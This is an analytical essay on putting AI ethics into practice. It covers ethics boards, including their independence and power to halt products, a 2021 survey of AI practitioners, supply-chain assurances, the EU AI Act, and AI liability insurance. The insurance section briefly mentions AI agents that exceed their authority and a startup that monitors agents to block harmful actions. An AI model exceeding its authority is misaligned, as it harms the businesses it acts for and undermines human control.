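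During verification, the team has to decide what justice means for a CV ranker. It decides that suitable men and suitable women should have the same chance of being ranked near the top. In a test with 100 of each, the software puts 80 of the men near the top but only 60 of the women. The diagnostic tool detects the gap, but the team has to find the cause, which is that the software marks people down for career breaks. Without that penalty, 78 of the men and 74 of the women are ranked near the top.

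The software is now fairer, but the team can't determine by testing whether a gap of four is acceptable. The head of product accepts it, and the startup publishes her name and reasons. A board member then asks who decided that the 200 applicants were suitable. If biased recruiters decided, the test may have missed some good candidates.

Six months after launch, the board audits the company and finds that its largest customer automatically rejects everyone outside the top fifty. The code hasn't changed, but the customer is using the product in the way applicants had objected to. An audit of the software alone would have missed this, which is a good argument for the evaluation phase and for auditing the whole company. The board wants the startup to drop the customer, which provides 40% of the startup's revenue, but the founders refuse.

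### Pay, independence and the power to stop

Under the proposal, the board must include a shutdown mechanism in the process, but Morley and colleagues don't say who would decide to use it. This is a serious gap, since a company is most likely to reject the board's advice when following it would be expensive. Giving the board a veto would solve that problem, but it might encourage practitioners to leave ethical decisions to the board, which was one of the objections to external audits. A weaker option would be to let the company decide but allow the board to publish its objection.

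Even that might be difficult. The authors define an independent board as one whose members don't work for the company but are close enough to it to see its documents, data and code. They suggest non-disclosure agreements if the company needs them. An agreement that protects source code is reasonable, but a broad one could also stop a board member from telling the public that the company had ignored a warning.

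The authors also ask whether the board that designs the process should audit it. The board can report without embarrassment that practitioners skipped a step. But if they followed every step and the product still hurt people, the board's own process may be to blame, which gives the board a reason not to look too closely. A separate auditor would be better placed to find that kind of failure, but would add to the cost.

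Paying board members raises a similar difficulty. Members who depend on a company's fees may hesitate to criticise it, while an unpaid board would probably attract people who can afford to work for nothing and might not have time to read much code. Morley and colleagues raise this question but don't answer it. They recognise that audits are expensive, especially for systems that keep learning and so need continuous checks. They suggest matching oversight to risk, so a program that ranks CVs would get more scrutiny than one that recommends recipes.

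Digital Catapult's partial pilot could not answer most of these questions. Its committee could only advise the startups, so the pilot did not test what happens when a board tries to stop a product. The authors encouraged others to run partial or complete pilots and to report failures as well as successes. They also promised further research. In the last of the three papers, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues asked practitioners what motivated them, what hindered them and what help they wanted.

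Later work on outside checks has raised the same questions. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance (checking other organisations' AI systems), the UK government treated limited access to information as a barrier and planned a voluntary code of ethics for the profession. In autumn 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture, already a large customer, although it would prefer pooled or government funding, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The nonprofit evaluator METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant number of free tokens to run AI models. It also depends on the companies for access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it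 access to their most capable internal models. METR's team at Anthropic has what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's terms are tighter. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit takes no payment, OpenAI decides on its requests for more access, and it cannot publish results about models used only inside the company. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings, but the published terms give it no power to stop a model. Anthropic likewise keeps responsibility for safety, as it stresses in *Partnering with Accenture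 on embedded evaluation* (2026).

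## The 2021 survey of AI practitioners

Tools and ethics boards are of little use to a developer who doesn't think there is a problem. In the earlier papers the team had assumed, to keep things simple, that practitioners knew about the ethical risks of AI, thought they mattered and were trying to deal with them. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, tested this assumption with four questions:

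- What do practitioners understand about the need to turn ethical principles into practice?
- What motivates them to do it?
- What barriers do they face?
- What help do they want and need?

### Who asked and who answered

Kinsey, Morley and Anat Elhalal of Digital Catapult conceived the paper. Morley wrote the survey, designed the interviews and drafted the text. Floridi oversaw the research, and all six authors edited the draft.

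The team used snowball sampling, in which people pass a survey on to others. They shared the link on social media and mailing lists and received 54 responses. They also interviewed six people in the UK, chosen from startups in Digital Catapult's accelerator, big technology companies and the public sector.

Five of the authors declared a tie to Digital Catapult. It funded Morley's work on the paper and employed Kinsey, Elhalal and Francesca Garcia, and Floridi chaired its ethics board. Digital Catapult offered practical help with AI ethics, so it stood to gain from a finding that developers wanted more such help. But the authors also reported complaints about ethics frameworks, the kind of help Digital Catapult offered.

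The sampling is a bigger problem, because people who open a survey about AI ethics probably care about the subject more than their colleagues do, and the team was partly trying to find out whether practitioners care. The team calls the work a pilot study and acknowledges that the sample is small and that people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The reported share of respondents from startups is also inconsistent with the counts. The authors give it as 36%, but they count 15 such people, which is 28% of 54. They list 15 people from startups, 6 from small and medium-sized firms, 9 from large corporations and 10 from mainly public bodies. That makes only 40, of which 15 is 37.5%. A total of 42 would give 36%, so some people may have skipped the question, but the authors don't explain the discrepancy.

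### What 54 people said

Each respondent counts for almost two percentage points, so the results are easier to judge as numbers of people.

| Answer | Share | People out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI ethically is very important | 91% | 49 |
| My company claims to follow the principles of privacy and security | 41% | 22 |
| My company claims to follow the principles of autonomy and solidarity | 7% | 4 |
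| Everyone involved should be responsible for ethical design | 24% | 13 |
| The executive team should be responsible | 13% | 7 |
| I have used ethical design specifications | 13% | 7 |
| I would find such specifications useful | 28% | 15 |
| I have used external ethical audits | 6% | 3 |

Morley and colleagues conclude that practitioners value ethical design but understand it narrowly, often as little more than data protection. This matches what startups had told Digital Catapult's advisers, that complying with GDPR was enough. The interviewees also took a narrow view, but a different one, repeatedly defining ethical AI as AI that isn't biased.

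The survey question is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it looks, because it was about which principles the respondent's company claimed to follow. A developer could care about autonomy but work for a company that never mentions it. It is also odd that only 22 people chose privacy, since data protection law covers nearly every company that handles personal data. Some respondents may have skipped the question, in which case the order of the principles is more reliable than the percentages.

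The figure for executives probably understates how many people hold them responsible. Thirteen respondents wanted everyone involved to be responsible, which presumably includes executives.

In the survey, more people wanted each kind of resource than had it, and the gap was widest for practical ones. The gap was eight people for design specifications and two for a code of conduct (11 had one and 13 would find one useful). The difference between those gaps is small to base a ranking on. Fewer than a third of respondents said they would find any particular resource useful, so demand was not overwhelming.

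Still, other researchers found a similar pattern. Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2021), in *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence*, studied ten organisations that used AI. The organisations knew the ethical debate well and wanted to engage with it, but used only a few of the measures researchers had proposed.

### Cost, responsibility, retaliation and vagueness

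The practitioners found it hard to justify the time and money that ethical design takes when nobody could show them a return. Seventeen respondents thought ethical design brought extra costs. Of these, 14 (82%) also thought it improved consumer trust and 10 (59%) thought it improved customer loyalty. The authors reason that trust should eventually lead to profit. But with 17 people, one different answer would change either percentage by almost six points, and these are opinions about customers rather than sales figures. Profit came last when all the respondents chose from nine possible benefits of ethical design.

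Responsibility was also unclear. Most respondents felt able to make the ethical decisions they were responsible for, but fewer than two-thirds knew whom to approach with a concern, expected that person to listen, or had enough time to think about the ethics of their work.

Survey respondents said they were fairly comfortable raising concerns, but interviewees said the opposite, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues (2022) report in *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* that Google told her to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. Google maintains that she resigned. The survey and interview answers may differ because people admit to fear more readily in conversation than on a form, or because the six interviewees had worse employers.

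Half of the respondents said they would leave their job over a serious ethical concern. This is easy to say in a survey, but Morley and colleagues think it gives workers some bargaining power, especially if they join a union.

The last barrier was the principles themselves. Interviewees complained that there were too many frameworks and that they seldom defined their terms. One found AI ethics "tick-boxy". Another said practitioners wanted to do the right thing, but "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". Several would have preferred enforceable standards.

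### The same problem between companies

While the survey asked who is responsible within a company, Digital Catapult's July 2021 report, *Challenges to Responsible AI Adoption in Industry*, looked at responsibility between companies. Its working group met for three workshops in 2020 and included people from Arm, the BBC, the Guardian, Rolls-Royce and Thales. AI was not the main business of these organisations, so they often bought or combined systems that others had built.

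The group identified 16 roles in an AI supply chain, such as owning the data, building the model and using it. A company that fills only some of these roles may not fully understand or control the system, and members were reluctant to take responsibility for such a system. Like the survey respondents, they wanted evidence that ethics brings a financial return. They were also frustrated by unclear regulation, although one member was wary of standards.

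As a remedy, they proposed a "chain of assurances", modelled on the Kimberley Process, which aims to keep conflict diamonds out of the world's supply. The owner of a dataset might assure the model's builder that people had consented to the use of their data, and a firm that processes data might give an assurance that it had trained its human labellers properly. Together, these would let a regulator or user see who was responsible for what.

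The comparison with diamonds has limits. A diamond doesn't change when it is sold, but an assurance about a model may be out of date once someone retrains it. Governments also control the trade in rough diamonds through the Kimberley Process, whereas joining a chain of assurances was voluntary. Digital Catapult itself called the idea "ill-defined" and planned a project to test it.

### What later studies found

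Researchers have since asked many more practitioners similar questions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, but more recent ones have found much greater awareness. In one, a researcher returned in 2023 to 26 people first interviewed in 2020, who also saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. So the 91% in the 2021 survey was probably too high for practitioners as a whole at the time, though it may be closer to the truth now.

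The barriers have lasted longer. Of the 161 studies, more than 120 report that companies put other work ahead of responsible AI, more than 120 report that practitioners lack the necessary knowledge or training, and more than 100 found the available guidance too abstract. This is far better evidence than 54 survey responses, but it is still mostly what practitioners told researchers, and only two of the studies ran controlled experiments.

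McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and eight said they lacked tools for assessing AI systems. A senior data analyst described showing company leaders several versions of a model, which the leaders chose between based on their financial targets. Some interviewees had noticed bias but felt unable to act because they expected resistance or their leaders had dismissed them before. On this point they agree with the six people interviewed in 2021 but not with the survey respondents.

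In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) question whether there is a gap between principles and practice to close. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, a field where almost everyone is committed to an ethical cause. The interviewees still disagreed about what was right, because police officers, compliance staff and those who support survivors notice different harms. For example, developers treat some features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but these features also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. The seemingly technical choice of which signs to use can affect whom the police investigate.

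If Do-Ngoc and Carmel are right, clearer principles and better tools will be of limited help. Developers also need a way to learn from the people a system might harm, and enough authority to use what those people say. Morley and colleagues would probably agree with some of this, since they wanted members of the public, especially from marginalised groups, to oversee how companies put AI ethics into practice.

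### Prompts, worked cases and training

Some of the proposals in the 2021 paper are small. One interviewee described ethics as "something else to do", so the authors suggest building it into software that developers already use to manage projects, such as Jira. A question would appear at the relevant stage, making ethics reviews as routine as code reviews. For instance, if a developer at a recruitment startup wanted to add a new source of CVs, a question about which applicants were missing from that source could appear before anyone closed the task.

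This would take little effort and reach people who would never open a separate framework. But developers under pressure can enter anything in a text box. Deng and colleagues found that teams without enough time or staff often treat documentation as only a compliance task.

Kinsey and her co-authors also want detailed case studies of good ethical design, written with the developers and the people affected, showing how it influenced the product's success. They had asked for worked examples in 2019 too. Such case studies could answer the complaints about vague principles and about cost, if companies were willing to publish them.

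Other proposals would require institutions to change. Universities would make practical ethics compulsory for students of computer science and related subjects, as medical schools do. Governments could adapt copyright law so that AI companies could share code for error-checking without fear of losing their rights to it. Governments could also require these companies to have a whistleblowing procedure that outsiders can audit. Ryan and colleagues, who held workshops with 19 practitioners, similarly recommend independent organisations that whistleblowers can trust.

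Morley and colleagues warn that no framework will produce the right answer every time. For example, they say that leaving race out of the training data might prevent discrimination in a credit model but make a medical model less accurate and harm patients. The medical case is more convincing than the credit case, since a model can still discriminate through correlated data. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, and treat this as a misunderstanding of fairness.

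### Can ethics do without the law?

The authors found that the law was companies' main motivation, because it was the only reason they readily accepted for spending more on ethics. Even so, the authors argue that the law can't replace ethics. A developer can learn from the law what a company could do, but not what it should do, and society may still find a legal product unacceptable. New laws also take years to write, while social attitudes can change quickly. Developers therefore need ethics for the grey areas. If the same grey area keeps causing harm, legislators may eventually write a law about it, a process that Floridi calls the normative cascade. The authors conclude that AI ethics needs some mechanism "other than the law" to enforce it.

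They are right that companies need ethical judgement on questions the law doesn't cover, but their own evidence suggests that most companies won't use it there. The principles that companies most often claimed to follow, privacy and security, were the ones backed by law. Some of the proposed alternatives also depend on the law, since requiring a company to have a whistleblowing procedure takes someone with the power to enforce it. A more modest version of the argument would be that the law should require companies to follow an ethical process but not prescribe the answer, much as Ethics as a Service combines a fixed procedure with changing content.

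Later evidence also suggests that law matters. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and privacy came first in all of them. Practitioners often cite regulation when they ask their managers for money, and even the prospect of a law can lead a company to hire staff and write policies. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 60% of organisations name GDPR as an influence on their responsible AI work, still more than name any other regulation.

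But McCormack and colleagues heard that firms tended to aim for the legal minimum and often treated fines as an acceptable risk. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and produces documents without changing its products. This is the same danger as ethics washing, and a badly designed law could encourage it.

The European Union's AI Act shows how slow legislation can be. It was still a proposal when the survey came out, and Morley and colleagues welcomed it as a sign that governments need not wait until a technology is entrenched to regulate it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Those for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported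 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

Many developers have yet to respond visibly to the AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) covers more than five million records from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Only about 1,500 mention the Act, and the statements about compliance mostly concern who is responsible for it, not how to achieve it. This doesn't show that companies are ignoring the Act, because many projects on the site probably have no duties under it. Respondents to a 15-person survey in *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) considered the Act highly important, but most of their organisations were still at an early stage of preparation and relied on manual checklists.

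### Insurance against AI harms

Several of the 2021 interviewees suggested AI companies should have to insure themselves against ethical harms. One thought no company should be allowed to develop AI without it. They hoped insurance would lead companies to assess the impact of their systems and check them regularly, as insurance and inspection had done for medical devices. Morley and colleagues included insurance among their proposals but did not judge whether compulsory insurance was feasible.

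In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy of this kind for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, systems that act on a company's behalf. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, it covers a business's own losses and claims by others. Covered causes include leaked data, unsafe output, an agent that exceeds its authority, and algorithmic discrimination. The policy fills a gap left by other insurers, which are increasingly excluding AI from standard business cover, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*.

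Cowbell's policy still falls short of what the interviewees had in mind, because it is voluntary and aimed at businesses that use AI agents, while they wanted to insure the companies that develop AI. A startup called Harbor comes closer to their hope that insurance would prevent harm. It plans to monitor all of a customer's AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer has a good reason to prevent harms that lead to claims, but much less reason to worry about a system that slowly takes decisions away from people if none of them sues.
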